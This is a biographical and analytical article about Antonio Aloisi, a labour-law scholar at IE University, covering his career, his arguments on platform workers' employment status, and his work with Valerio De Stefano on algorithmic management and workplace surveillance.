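# Antonio Aloisi, labour-law scholar at IE University: career, collaborators and policy work

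## Education, academic posts and the turn to digital labour

Antonio Aloisi is an Italian labour lawyer and an associate professor of law at IE University in Madrid. He studies how digital technology affects work and the law that governs it. Since 2015 he has pursued three legal questions, roughly one after the other: whether people who work through apps are employees, how an employer's power changes when software exercises it, and which European rules should limit that power. He wrote *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022) with Valerio De Stefano, also a labour lawyer, and he advises public bodies such as the European Commission and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards.

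### The basic terms

Suppose a courier delivers restaurant meals by bicycle under a contract that describes her as self-employed. An app offers her deliveries for fees she did not set and tracks her location through her phone, and customers rate her. If her ratings fall, she gets fewer offers, and the company may eventually close her account.

She does platform work, meaning paid work found through a digital platform. In an interview with Morning Future, an online magazine about work, Aloisi divided it into services in the physical world, such as hers, and remote tasks that people can do from anywhere. Many of the jobs are old ones, from deliveries and cleaning to legal advice. Aloisi said the new element is the "invisible intermediary", the digital infrastructure between worker and customer.

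An employment relationship is the legal tie under which a person works under another's direction, a position lawyers call subordination, and in return has labour-law protection. Whether a courier has one affects entitlements such as minimum wages and sick pay. The label in the contract does not settle the question, and Aloisi (2015) argued in *Commoditized Workers* that a close look at how people actually carry out the work can overturn that label. He was also sceptical of the flexibility that platforms advertise. Workers can choose when to log in, but their hours on the app affect both pay and ranking, so those who want to earn a significant sum may end up working longer days than standard employees.

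Employers hold managerial prerogatives, the legal powers to direct, monitor and discipline workers. The company a courier works for has very similar powers. It uses the app to tell her where to go, monitors her through her phone and customers, and can cut her off, yet her contract calls her self-employed. Aloisi told Morning Future that this combination of extensive control and self-employed status needed urgent attention.

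Algorithmic management is the use of software to carry out or support managers' tasks, such as hiring, scheduling, rating and dismissal. The idea already appeared in *Commoditized Workers*, before Aloisi made it a subject of its own, where he observed that rating systems give customers part of the employer's supervisory power.

Algorithmic management is also possible outside platforms. One example in CORDIS, the EU's public database of the research it funds, is a wristband that tracks workers and collects sensitive information about them. A warehouse worker with a permanent contract and full labour-law protection could wear one. So a court that declared the courier an employee would decide what protection she gets, but not how far software may direct and watch her.

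### From Bocconi to the doctorate

Aloisi took an integrated master's degree in law at Bocconi University in Milan in 2013, according to *Antonio Aloisi*, his current faculty page at IE University. He was then a trainee in the Milan office of Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, an international law firm, in 2013–14, and worked in the cabinet office of the Italian Ministry of Education in Rome in 2014–16. His work there concerned schools, and *Aloisi, Antonio*, a biography from the European University Institute in Florence, mentions a long-term policy framework for school reform.

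Neither job was obviously connected to platforms, but his paper *Commoditized Workers* went online in August 2015, while he was still at the ministry. In 2016 he was a visiting researcher at the law school of Saint Louis University in Missouri. Miriam Cherry, an employment-law scholar there, became his co-author on intermediate categories, which are legal statuses between employee and self-employed that carry some but not all labour protections.

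Bocconi awarded him a doctorate in business and social law, *summa cum laude*, in 2018. In his thesis, *Facing the challenges of platform-mediated labour* (Aloisi, 2018), he asked whether existing employment law could cope with work through apps. His advisors were Stefano Liebman, then dean of Bocconi's law school, and De Stefano, then at the University of Leuven in Belgium.

### How digital labour became the subject

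The usual account of how this interest began comes from a short Bocconi profile, Todesco's *Gig Economy*, written while Aloisi was a doctoral student. It dates the interest to late 2014 and links it to an *Economist* cover on "workers on tap" and to the fourth Conference on Regulating for Decent Work, which the ILO "launched" in Geneva.

Those dates need a small adjustment. The *Economist* issue on the on-demand economy was dated 3–9 January 2015, according to Asian Beacon's *The Future of Work* (2015). IZA World of Labor's *4th Conference on Regulating for Decent Work* (2015) lists the conference for 8–10 July 2015. A labour-law research centre at the University of Catania had posted the call for papers on 22 October 2014, in CSDLE's *The Fourth Conference of the Regulating for Decent Work Network* (2014), with a general deadline of 31 January 2015. If "launched" refers to that call, Todesco's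 date is right for the conference, and the *Economist* issue appeared while the call was still open.

Todesco presents the cover and the conference as markers of the time, without claiming that either caused the interest. But Aloisi did know the magazine's coverage, because *Commoditized Workers* cites its briefing of 3 January 2015. He first posted that paper on 4 August 2015, less than four weeks after the Geneva conference closed. It came out in 2016 in a special issue of the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* on the gig economy. Aloisi was early to the topic, but others were working on it too. De Stefano (2016), introducing the issue in *Crowdsourcing, the Gig-Economy and the Law*, remarked that the topic was "very 'hip'" and in the headlines almost every day.

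The publication list that Aloisi (2024) keeps online shows the change of subject. In 2014 he published a note on whether an employer may choose which trade union to bargain with, and in 2015 one on disciplinary dismissal, both ordinary topics for a young Italian labour lawyer. His journal papers on platforms begin in 2016 and soon outnumber everything else, though a note on workplace bullying appeared as late as 2018. The older topics remain relevant to platform work, where it is still debated who may bargain collectively and on what grounds a company may get rid of a courier.

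IE University's *Antonio Aloisi*, a separate profile for applicants to its law degree, gives a more personal account that starts earlier. It traces his interest to his student life at Bocconi, where he ran for a seat on the university's board and became curious about collective action. During a gap semester in London, he decided to devote his career to "shaping the future of work". The profile doesn't date the semester but places it after he had started at the law firm, so it was in 2013 at the earliest. The two accounts are broadly compatible if he chose the general field in London and the events of 2014–15 led him to the particular subject.

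IE also credits his doctoral mentors with encouraging his enthusiasm for socio-legal research, which studies how law works in society as well as what it provides. In his thesis acknowledgements, Aloisi thanked Liebman and De Stefano for their mentorship, also named Cherry, and wrote of them, "I owe them a lot." His publication list supports this at least for De Stefano and Cherry, who both became regular co-authors.

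Aloisi told Todesco at the time that the subject seemed worth a doctorate because platforms had presented themselves as mere intermediaries and "have now become akin to employers". He conceded that the number of workers affected was relatively small. Several years later he told Morning Future that the best-supported studies still put platform work at only 1% to 4% of the working population in Europe, but he said it deserved attention because platforms were a test-bed for practices that were spreading to all sectors. A study of couriers alone could not establish that these practices were spreading, and his next large project looked beyond platforms.

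### Florence, Madrid and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship

Aloisi taught at Bocconi from 2017 to 2019 and spent the academic year 2018–19 as a postdoctoral Max Weber Fellow at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university in Florence. He planned to use the year to turn his thesis into a book. His publication list of January 2024 includes no such book, but parts of the thesis seem to have come out separately. A 2020 essay has the same title as the thesis's first part, "Hierarchies without firms?"

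He joined IE University as an assistant professor in 2019. The following year the European Commission awarded him a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Individual Fellowship, a grant that encourages researchers to move between countries and sectors. IE University's *Antonio Aloisi, assistant professor at IE Law School* describes the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme as the EU's flagship programme for doctoral education and postdoctoral training. His fellowship was the first at IE's law school and the eighth at the university, according to IE University's announcement of the award, *Boss Ex Machina*. It ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2022, according to a record from the German research institute GSI, also titled *Boss Ex Machina*.

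The project, also called "Boss Ex Machina", dealt with managerial prerogatives exercised with the help of software. Aloisi proposed to collect concrete cases, check whether the practices were lawful and then ask whether EU law was adequate to deal with them. When he won the award, he said that the Covid-19 crisis was speeding up existing trends "in factories, warehouses, offices and even private houses", which could result in more hierarchy and control.

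Aloisi later called the fellowship "truly life-changing". He said it took him out of the comfort zone of labour law and into data protection and non-discrimination law, and he built a course syllabus on the project's main topics. His publications partly support this account. Most of his titles from before 2020 concern employment status and collective bargaining. By 2023 he was writing about the reach of EU anti-discrimination law, and in 2024 he published an article that treats data protection, non-discrimination and collective rights together as limits on algorithmic management. But in 2019, before the grant, he and Elena Gramano, another Italian labour lawyer, had published "Artificial intelligence is watching you at work", on digital surveillance of employees. The fellowship seems to have given him the time and the broader legal knowledge to pursue a question he already had.

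IE promoted Aloisi to associate professor in 2024, though his website still lists his earlier rank. That year he was also a visiting professor at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in São Paulo and an Emile Noël Fellow at New York University law school's centre for the study of European integration.

The New York project is slightly surprising after the thesis, which had defended existing legal concepts against calls to replace them. According to the Jean Monnet Program's *Antonio Aloisi*, the project aimed to "revolutionize the classical model of labor regulation". On this view, some labour rules still assume a fixed workplace, fixed hours and a chain of command, which hinders hybrid work, the four-day week and other arrangements that might suit both workers and the environment. He wanted to replace that model with one that covers all workers, offers flexibility on their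 terms and gives them a say in how work is organised. He may not have changed his mind, since the thesis was mainly about who deserves protection and the New York project was about the assumptions built into the rules for people who already have it, but the project does suggest that his confidence in existing labour law has limits.

### Present roles

Aloisi teaches European and comparative labour law at IE, where he also introduces students to the regulation of digital technology and platforms. He still lectures at Bocconi on platforms and workplace automation. He belongs to LawAhead, IE's centre on the legal profession.

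His main institutional role is co-leading Lawtomation, IE's centre for law and automation. The European Commission co-finances it through the Erasmus+ programme as a Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence, a title that supports teaching and research on European matters. The centre's scholars come from IE's schools of law, business, and science and technology. Some study how courts use technology and test whether machine-learning models can predict the outcome of disputes. Others study automated decisions by public authorities, where citizens may be unable to find out how a decision was made.

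The research line closest to Aloisi's own work, "Algorithmic Bosses", continues the Marie Skłodowska-Curie project. It examines whether existing rules on data protection, discrimination, health and safety, and collective rights are enough when employers delegate personnel decisions to software. De Stefano sits on the centre's advisory board. In announcing the fifth edition of its conference, Lawtomation Days, Lawtomation recalled that the EU's 2024 AI Act was still a proposal when IE conceived the centre. Its researchers have therefore been able to follow the law from draft to application.

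Aloisi is also a fellow of IE's UNESCO Chair in AI Ethics and Governance. The philosopher Ted Lechterman holds the chair, whose purpose, according to IE University's *Unesco Chair in AI Ethics and Governance*, is to promote UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a set of international principles for responsible use of the technology. IE launched the chair on 28 October 2024. In June 2025 Aloisi spoke on a panel about AI in the judiciary at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok. He discussed the use of AI in Spanish legal practice, according to IE University's *Theodore Lechterman leads discussion on AI in Scientific Research*.

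## Are platform workers employees?

Aloisi argued that many platform workers are employees and that courts could reach this result under existing law. He made the argument most fully in his 2018 doctoral thesis, but parts of it appeared earlier in the case studies in *Commoditized Workers* and in a 2017 article with Cherry on intermediate categories.

### The case studies and the thesis

For *Commoditized Workers*, Aloisi read the terms that platforms make users accept and compared the platforms on payment, legal status, sickness, overtime and dispute resolution. His cases included Uber, Amazon Mechanical Turk, TaskRabbit, Handy and Wonolo. Mechanical Turk, which dates from 2005, splits a service into very small online tasks, such as tagging photographs or transcribing podcasts. Client firms choose and rate the workers, and pay only for work they accept.

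Aloisi granted that such companies may help people find a job or top up their pay. But he found that the companies shifted much of their business risk to workers and avoided costs such as unemployment insurance, and that pay often fell far short of the minimum wage.

Terms of service are better evidence of the powers a company reserves for itself than of what happens in day-to-day work. In his thesis, Aloisi also used academic studies, press investigations and unstructured interviews, though he admitted that some of his examples amounted to "anecdotal empiricism".

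The thesis has four parts. In the first he asks what sort of firm a platform is. In the second he challenges two supposed myths, that technology will soon abolish work and that the standard employment relationship is in terminal crisis. He then examines working conditions and the European rules that might already apply to them, and finishes with the workers' legal status and some policy proposals.

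### The "Cerberus firm"

The first part starts with economist Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why firms hire people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. Buying work this way means repeatedly finding someone, agreeing on terms and checking the result. An employee agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits, which saves the firm most of that trouble.

In *Hierarchies without firms?* (2020), an essay based on this part of the thesis, Aloisi argued that platforms enjoy the advantages of both arrangements. Software lowers the cost of searching, pricing and checking so much that a company can buy labour one delivery at a time, while tracking and ratings still let it direct the workers.

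In his thesis, Aloisi called the platform company a "Cerberus firm", after the three-headed dog of Greek myth. Like a market, it connects people who are formally independent. Like a conventional firm, it recruits, directs and disciplines its workers, though it presents itself as a middleman. Like a network, it matches supply with demand and becomes more useful as more people join.

Aloisi thought platforms exercised a more invasive form of old-fashioned control and were not a new kind of firm. He likened platform work to industrial homeworking and to day labour on the docks. The comparison matters for the legal argument because platforms would have a better claim to rules of their own if they really were unprecedented.

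### One courier, five stages

The label in a contract does not settle a worker's status, so Aloisi followed the relationship between worker and platform through five stages. The bicycle courier from the previous section can illustrate them.

To register, a worker hands over personal data and bank details and clicks "I agree" on terms she cannot negotiate. Food-delivery companies usually wanted adults with a work permit, a recent phone with a data plan, a willingness to work weekends or late evenings, and a "sense of responsibility", a phrase Aloisi marked "(sic!)". These requirements read more like a job advertisement than an invitation to independent businesses.

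The next stage is selection. On some platforms workers bid for a task, on others an algorithm matches them with it, and on others they apply and offer long-term availability. Algorithmic matching is probably the closest to how couriers receive orders through an app. The thesis has little on couriers at this stage, and its examples come mainly from online work and from Uber, which hid the passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the trip.

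There is much more evidence once the courier starts work. The company strongly recommends a uniform and gives her a branded backpack. She goes to a set meeting point, logs in, waits for an order, and then follows the suggested route against a timer. She pays the running costs and is responsible if she has an accident. Some companies had also introduced rigid weekly shifts, and couriers who declined them could lose hours or access to later shifts.

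Meanwhile the tracking and the ratings continue, and the company does not disclose how it assesses her performance. It can deactivate her account without giving a reason. She can't take her ratings to a competitor, so she would lose the reputation she has built up if she left. Aloisi addressed the reasonable objection that a customer rates the work after it is over, whereas an employer gives orders during it. He replied that the threat of a bad rating controls how the worker behaves throughout the job.

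Finally she gets paid, either per delivery or by the hour with bonuses. Payment per delivery pushes her to ride faster and puts her in competition with other couriers. The company can also change the rate, as UberEats did in Britain when it cut its reward per trip from £5 to £4 at some times of the week and to £3 at others.

Some details count against employment. She supplies her own bicycle, and Deliveroo let its couriers work for competitors. Some contracts also allowed a courier to send a substitute, whereas employees normally have to do the work themselves. Aloisi thought it very difficult in practice to find a replacement, but recognised that the clause was an obstacle in court. In 2017 it helped Deliveroo defeat a claim for union recognition in Britain.

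### From control to employment status

Aloisi's argument from these facts has two premises. The first is that platforms exercise an employer's powers, though he did not claim this of all platforms. In his comparison, the power to direct workers is strong in passenger transport, simple manual jobs and routine online tasks, but "tenuous" in complex manual jobs and non-routine online work. He wrote that it could be wrong to regard all platform work as bogus self-employment.

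He also reported a British survey that only partly fits his account. Fewer than four in ten respondents said the way their work was organised made them feel like their own boss. But people who drove passengers in their own vehicles, one of the groups he considered most tightly controlled, were the most likely to say so. Feeling independent is not the legal test, but the result is a reason for care before calling every driver's freedom an illusion.

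The second premise is that existing legal concepts can capture this kind of control. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, an employment relationship exists when someone works for another person for a certain period, under that person's direction and for pay. National courts weigh a longer list of factors, such as working hours, integration into the business and who bears the financial risk. No single factor is decisive, and none requires that a human supervisor give the orders.

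This flexibility also weakens the argument. Aloisi called the tests "notoriously malleable" and accepted that courts using them might disagree. His main example was the London employment tribunal that ruled on Uber in 2016. The tribunal noted that Uber fixed the fares, set the default route and used ratings almost as a disciplinary procedure. Yet the drivers had claimed, and won, only the British status of "worker", an intermediate category with a minimum wage and paid holidays but no protection against unfair dismissal. Aloisi considered this a partial victory at best.

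He concluded from the two premises that courts should fully apply existing law before legislators create new rules. Platforms were still young and changing, so a special statute might preserve a passing business model or multiply exceptions. He thought platform workers mainly needed a clear framework and better enforcement.

Aloisi and De Stefano also argued that self-employed people should keep the right to bargain collectively unless they own and run a genuine and significant business. On that view, a courier who went to court to be recognised as an employee and lost could still join with others to negotiate her pay.

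### The trouble with an intermediate category

In 2015, Seth Harris and Alan Krueger proposed that the United States create an intermediate legal status, called "independent workers", for platform workers who resemble employees in some ways and the self-employed in others. Aloisi and Cherry tested the idea in 2017 by examining Canada, Italy and Spain, which already had such categories.

Canada's "dependent contractor" category was perhaps the most successful. It extended laws written for employees to vulnerable tradespeople and small businesses. In Italy, companies exploited "parasubordinate" status because it was cheaper than standard employment, and some workers who should have been employees lost rights as a result. Spain's category covered very few people because it required workers to depend on one client for 75% of their income and imposed other burdensome conditions.

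The two authors distrusted an intermediate category chiefly because of what happened in Italy. A status meant to give the self-employed more protection can also let companies save money by reclassifying their employees. They later titled a chapter on the subject "Tertium non datur", Latin for "there is no third option". The Canadian case suggests that this is a little too strong. The outcome seems to depend on whether the new category extends protection to more people or gives employers a way to avoid it, though three countries are not many to base a general rule on.

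### Ichino's alternative

The Italian labour lawyer Pietro Ichino makes an opposing case from the same economics. In *A New Labour Law for Platform Workers and Umbrella Companies*, Ichino (2018) set Coase's view of the employment contract beside that of another economist, Frank Knight. Coase thought the contract's purpose was to save the firm from endless negotiation. Knight saw it as a kind of insurance, in which the employer takes the business risk and the worker gets a steady income. Twentieth-century labour law combined the two by requiring employers who wanted the power to command to provide the insurance.

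Ichino argued that platforms are undoing this bargain. If a company can find a proofreader or a carrier at any moment for almost nothing, it has less reason to hire one permanently and can replace one lasting contract with many short ones. The workers need security as much as before, but subordination no longer identifies who needs it. Dependence on a single client doesn't identify them either, because these workers may have many clients. Some protections are also hard to fit into such short contracts. If an electrician has a hundred customers, it is unclear which of them should pay her sick leave or make sure that she rests at the weekend.

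He therefore proposed to protect people according to their need for security, whether or not anyone directs their work, and to give what he called "independent proletarians" a distinct set of rights. One practical tool was the umbrella company, which formally employs people who find their own clients. One such company, Smart, operated in nine European countries and had an agreement with Deliveroo in Belgium that covered about two thousand people. It guaranteed couriers a minimum payment however many deliveries they made and helped pay for their bicycles and phones.

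Aloisi seems not to have answered Ichino directly, but *Hierarchies without firms?* contains the material for a reply. Aloisi agreed that technology had made it much cheaper to buy labour in small pieces, but denied that companies had given up command in exchange. If he is right, the old bargain still applies to these companies, and they are keeping their power over workers without providing the insurance that should come with it.

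Aloisi and Ichino disagree less about principle than about what platforms do, which varies from one platform to another. Ichino's description fits an electrician who deals directly with customers and sets her own prices, but it fits the courier much less well because the company sets her fee and suggests her route. His proposal would be most useful where Aloisi found control "tenuous" and a claim to employee status would probably fail. The Italian experience is still a warning that a company might prefer to move its couriers into Ichino's regime too.

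Aloisi and De Stefano also answered the broader complaint that employment is too rigid for a digital economy, calling the employment relationship an "innovation facilitator" in a 2020 article. The reasoning again draws on Coase. As Aloisi explained in *Hierarchies without firms?*, an employment contract leaves many details open, so managers can assign new tasks without negotiating each one. A company can therefore quickly try a new technology or reorganise its work.

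This is a good reply to anyone who sees employment law as merely a cost. But it doesn't show that platforms would choose to employ people, because by Aloisi's account the Cerberus firm already gets much of this flexibility without employing them.

### The Italian courier rulings

In April 2018 a court in Turin rejected the claim of six couriers for Foodora, a food-delivery company, who said that they were employees and that the company had dismissed them for labour agitation. In *The Labor Rights of Riders and Other Gig Workers*, Aloisi and his thesis advisor, Liebman, objected that the court had treated the couriers' freedom to choose whether to make themselves available as decisive. They also objected that it had relied on a thirty-year-old precedent about moped couriers without considering how digital tools had since strengthened an employer's control.

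Liebman and Aloisi also objected to the court's reading of a 2015 provision that extends employees' guarantees to nominally independent workers whose client organises their work. They thought the reading was so narrow that it contradicted both the provision's text and its purpose. The provision resembles the Canadian model in that it extends employment protection to more people without requiring them to prove that they are employees. Courts elsewhere were no more consistent. Liebman and Aloisi cited rulings against couriers in Paris and London, and in their favour in Belgium and Valencia.

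The higher courts came closer to their view. The Turin appeal court in 2019 and Italy's Court of Cassation in January 2020 both applied the 2015 provision to Foodora couriers, giving them protections of employment law without classifying them as employees. In November 2020 a court in Palermo went further and, in the first Italian ruling of its kind, classified a courier for Glovo, another delivery company, as an employee. It found that his freedom to choose when to work was more apparent than real, because the platform's scoring system affected which shifts he could get. Aloisi discussed the case in a 2021 note, "Demystifying flexibility, exposing the algorithmic boss".

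The Palermo ruling supports his claim that the existing concept of employment can cover a courier. It gives less support to leaving the matter to the courts, since the first judges in Turin had applied the same concept and reached the opposite result. Couriers had to sue to learn their employment status, and a win against one company did not settle it for people working for another. EU legislators later tried to shift some of that burden to the platforms through the presumption of employment in the Platform Work Directive.

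## What happens when software exercises the employer's power?

The Palermo ruling classified the Glovo courier as an employee, but employers may lawfully direct and monitor employees. The legal limits on doing so with software also matter to warehouse packers and office workers whose employee status nobody disputes.

### From couriers to ordinary workplaces

By 2019 De Stefano thought the debate about automation had neglected this question. In *Machines Aren't Only Coming for Your Job but for Much More* (2019), a post on the blog Global Workplace Law & Policy, he described software that scans work emails and texts to track productivity, identify the most innovative staff and detect deviant behaviour. He accepted that technology could help with monotonous or dangerous jobs, but worried that it could also add to stress and hide programmers' biases by appearing objective.

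He then edited a special issue of the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* on automation and labour protection, for which Aloisi and Gramano (2019) wrote *Artificial intelligence is watching you at work*. They covered devices from badges and tablets to exoskeletons and face-recognition systems, all of which collect data that an employer can combine and use for many purposes. A badge that opens the office door, for instance, can also show how long its owner spends at lunch. Aloisi and Gramano thought this reuse of data led to a "genetic variation" in employers' powers. They also examined surveillance law in France, Germany and Italy and pointed out loopholes in it.

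In *Introducing the Algorithmic Boss*, a 2021 article for IE University, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that platform work "was only the appetizer" and that other sectors were now adopting the ratings, automatic task allocation and game-like incentives that platforms had tried out. During the pandemic, essential workers also received wearable devices meant to guard against the virus, and scattered teams moved to online collaboration tools.

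The two authors also thought the purpose of surveillance had changed. Employers once used data mainly to describe what had happened, such as where work was held up. Machine learning helps them predict what people will do. In *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order*, a speech from December 2025 that he later updated, De Stefano gave the examples of workers who may be about to join a union, become parents or resign. An employer who acts on such a prediction penalises people for something they have not done and may never do.

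Aloisi and De Stefano were too optimistic in their 2021 article when they expected the long fight over couriers' legal status to "probably end soon". The EU did not adopt the Platform Work Directive until 2024, and member states then had two more years to apply it.

### What employees in Italy and Spain experienced

Aloisi set out three research questions in the final report on CORDIS for his fellowship project, "Boss Ex Machina". Is employers' authority the same today as in the past? How do companies manage people in "regular workplaces" outside the gig economy? And can existing law deal with authority that technology has intensified?

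To answer the second question, he studied private-sector employees in Italy and Spain whose companies had modern, though not necessarily digital, human-resources practices. He found that rigid monitoring, constant instructions and excessive reporting duties limited the employees' autonomy.

In *Algorithmic management meets EU law*, slides for a conference in Paris on AI and safety at work, Aloisi (2022) described employees who were micromanaged and constantly assessed, including by co-workers and customers. These employees had to report on their own work too often and had limited control over their goals, methods and pace. Some of the technology worked badly, some of the data meant little, and company decisions could seem arbitrary.

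In the slides, Aloisi also reports finding few modern tools in these workplaces, which complicates the idea of an algorithmic boss. The way a company was organised explained more of the effect on workers than the technology did. Having to log every task in a spreadsheet, for example, puts a worker under close control without any AI. Where managers did have new tools, they used them to extend their authority and make it routine.

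It is hard to know how far these results apply elsewhere, because neither the final report nor the slides include the number of employees who took part or how Aloisi chose them. Even a well-chosen small group could show only what such control is like for the people under it, not how common it is. The study also could not easily isolate the effect of software, since some of the companies may have used very little of it.

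For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece. The workers had serious concerns about new technologies but tended to "see through" them, which seems to offer some support for Aloisi's finding that organisation matters more than tools. *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces*, a joint study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the UN's International Labour Organization, covered logistics and healthcare in Italy, France, India and South Africa, which makes it easier to see whether a practice is specific to one industry or country.

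According to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, digital monitoring and algorithmic management have reached all kinds of workplaces in most sectors and countries. This is consistent with the scarcity Aloisi found if many companies use the technology but few use it heavily. But his study is better evidence that employees dislike close control than that algorithms now manage them.

### The partnership with Valerio De Stefano

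De Stefano took a similar route to the subject a few years earlier. He earned his law degree at Bocconi in 2006 and his doctorate in 2011, according to IE University's catalogue entry for *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until 2014 while working part-time at an international law firm, then spent three years as an officer at the International Labour Office in Geneva. After a period at Leuven, he moved to Canada, where he is a professor at Osgoode Hall, York University's law school in Toronto. In 2022 he became Canada Research Chair in Innovation, Law and Society, a post worth 600,000 Canadian dollars over five years, according to YFile, the university's news site.

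He and Aloisi began writing together before Aloisi finished the thesis. In 2017 they and Six Silberman published a manifesto for reforming the gig economy, and in 2018 the two published a study of the European legal framework for digital labour platforms. Their joint work then shifted, as Aloisi's own did, from the status of platform workers to the surveillance of other workers.

Their first book together was *Il tuo capo è un algoritmo* (2020), written for Italian readers and subtitled "Against inhuman work". According to the publisher's description, which Aloisi reproduces on his website, there are no good or bad technologies, only distorted or informed uses of them. The English book followed two years later, with an official summary stating that technology "is never neutral". The two positions can be reconciled. A scheduling program can serve workers or harm them, but someone has decided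 what it should optimise before a manager switches it on.

### The argument of *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*

In the English book, Aloisi and De Stefano (2022) argued that digital tools were more likely to replace managerial roles and intensify work than to cause mass job losses. The year before, they had written more sharply that technology was "making workers obedient and managers superfluous".

The legal part of the argument depends on what an employment contract does. In *Boss ex machina*, a chapter that came out of the fellowship, Aloisi (2023) explained that the contract both creates the employer's supremacy and moderates it through mandatory rules, fair procedures and collective agreements, which he called "controlling factors". De Stefano has stressed how unusual this power is. An employer can often tell workers what to wear, which a landlord normally can't do with tenants.

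These controlling factors developed when human supervisors watched workers. A supervisor could watch only some workers some of the time, and this limit protected workers without being written into law. Software removes this practical limit without adding a legal one. In *The laws and flaws of AI management in the workplace*, an article for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, Aloisi argued that this change strains fairness, transparency, equal treatment, due process and proportionality.

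In De Stefano's example, a system requires a warehouse worker to pack a certain number of boxes every ten minutes. Suppose the number is thirty and she packs twenty-six because her station gets the heavier goods. The software records only the shortfall. After several such days it marks her as a slow worker, and her manager gives her a warning or dismisses her.

A worker who falls behind because her boxes are heavy might point this out to a human supervisor. When software scores her work, she may not know how the company set the target or whether it allows for weight, so she has trouble showing that it is unfair. If a pregnant or disabled colleague also falls behind, neither can easily tell whether the system disadvantages certain people. The software monitors her every second of the shift, which may be out of proportion to what the company needs to know. When she complains, she reaches a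 manager who did not design the score and may not understand it either.

The manager could overrule the system, but De Stefano thinks few would. A company has paid a lot for software that identifies unproductive staff, and a manager who ignores it takes a personal risk. Users also often have no effective way to report mistakes to the programmers, so the next packer at that station may face the same target.

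De Stefano describes her dismissal as "the employer deciding through technology", not as a decision by the software. The distinction matters legally because pay, shifts and discipline have long been subjects of collective bargaining, and they remain so when a program calculates them.

The book's remaining claim, that societies can and must govern technology, follows from this. If the target reflects an employer's choice, someone can require the employer to explain, negotiate or change it. The authors called for a "human in command" approach, and in the last part of the book they made proposals for what they called future-proof labour law, including collective negotiation over algorithms.

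### Reception

De Stefano told YFile that he and Aloisi wrote the book for the average reader. The business scholars Killoran and Park (2025), writing in *Media Review*, thought the pair had succeeded. The reviewers praised the accessible style and personal anecdotes, and liked the authors' recognition that algorithms are not inherently bad. The book also convinced them that governments needed to intervene.

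Killoran and Park's one criticism was that Aloisi and De Stefano placed too much responsibility on governments and too little on companies. They wrote that a firm that adopts intrusive surveillance is not "an innocent bystander" and should design its management to protect workers' dignity whether or not the law requires it.

Aloisi and De Stefano could answer that the laws they want would bind those same companies, and that labour law exists so that workers don't have to rely on an employer's goodwill. But the criticism has some merit, because Aloisi's own study found that organisation mattered more than technology. He has since addressed managers more directly, advising them in his article for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation to resist "the latest shiny dashboard" and consider whether a less intrusive tool would do.

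Killoran and Park also observed, without complaint, that most of the book's regulatory material concerns gig workers such as Uber drivers and food couriers. That may be the more serious limitation, because the book was meant to show that algorithmic management had become a general problem, but the best-documented cases still came from platforms.

Other reviews were positive, though the book's listing at the bookseller Schweitzer selects their favourable parts. A reviewer in *Labor History* found the book "exquisitely written", and one in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, the journal of De Stefano's law school, enjoyed it from cover to cover. Thinkers50 (2022), an organisation that ranks management thinkers, listed Aloisi among people to watch and cited both the book and the fellowship project.

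### Has the claim about jobs held up?

To support the claim that AI intensifies work, Aloisi has cited a survey in which 77% of employees who used AI reported that it had lowered their productivity and increased their workload. He wrote that this would not surprise anyone familiar with workplace automation. The figure gives his claim some support, but it records people's impressions. It cannot support the separate claim that AI will not cause mass job losses, because it leaves out anyone who has already lost a job to AI.

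The usual argument against expecting mass job losses is that people have predicted them before. Bernicchia-Freeman (2023), in a review of *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, recalled a 1964 cover of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* on which a six-armed robot displaced a factory worker. More than fifty years later, the magazine ran another cover, with a robot arm pulling an office worker away from a computer. The book has a section in the same spirit, titled "The 'Robocalypse' is Postponed to a Later Date".

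Past false alarms about job loss are a good reason to distrust new ones, but they are weak evidence about a technology that can do things its predecessors could not. The book appeared in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and AI can now do far more office work than it could then. *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, still described mass technological unemployment as elusive and said that AI was taking over bosses' tasks instead, but it hedged by saying that AI is "not (yet?)" coming for workers' jobs.

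Mass unemployment is also a high threshold for proving the book's forecast wrong. Companies could end many people's careers by no longer hiring junior staff in a few occupations, without much effect on the national figures. So the forecast is less secure in 2026 than when the authors made it, even if mass unemployment has not arrived.

Neither author seems to have withdrawn the forecast. Their later work is mostly about control over people who still have jobs, where their evidence is stronger. But some of their other views depend on the forecast. According to Killoran and Park, the authors objected to universal basic income partly because recipients would still have to work to supplement it, and so would still face algorithmic management. That objection makes sense only if there is enough work for them.

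### Managers and workers in the 2025 chapter

Aloisi and De Stefano have revised their view of managers. In 2021 they called managers superfluous, but in Aloisi's study of Italy and Spain managers were using technology to expand their authority. Aloisi and De Stefano combined the two ideas in *AI at Work, Algorithmic Bosses, and the Ambivalence of Automation* (2025), where they argued that managers and workers are both "augmented and disempowered" by systems that intensify control while reducing autonomy.

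The chapter opens Biasi's edited volume on AI and labour law and starts from the question "what do bosses do?". The economist Stephen Marglin used the same question as the title of a 1974 essay, where he argued that factory hierarchy developed more to control workers than for technical efficiency. The question is useful again if a boss's job is increasingly to pass on what a system recommends.

Aloisi has described software that reminds warehouse managers when part of their team falls below average on performance indicators. These managers know more about their teams than earlier supervisors did, but have less freedom to act on their own judgement. If the system calculates the average from that same team, some people will nearly always be below it, however hard everyone works, and the manager still has to respond to the reminder.

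This version of the argument is more convincing than the slogan about superfluous managers. It explains why companies still employ managers, and it fits De Stefano's observation that they rarely contradict the system. If it is right, managers also have their own reason to want limits on the software, although they may be reluctant to side with their staff against the company.

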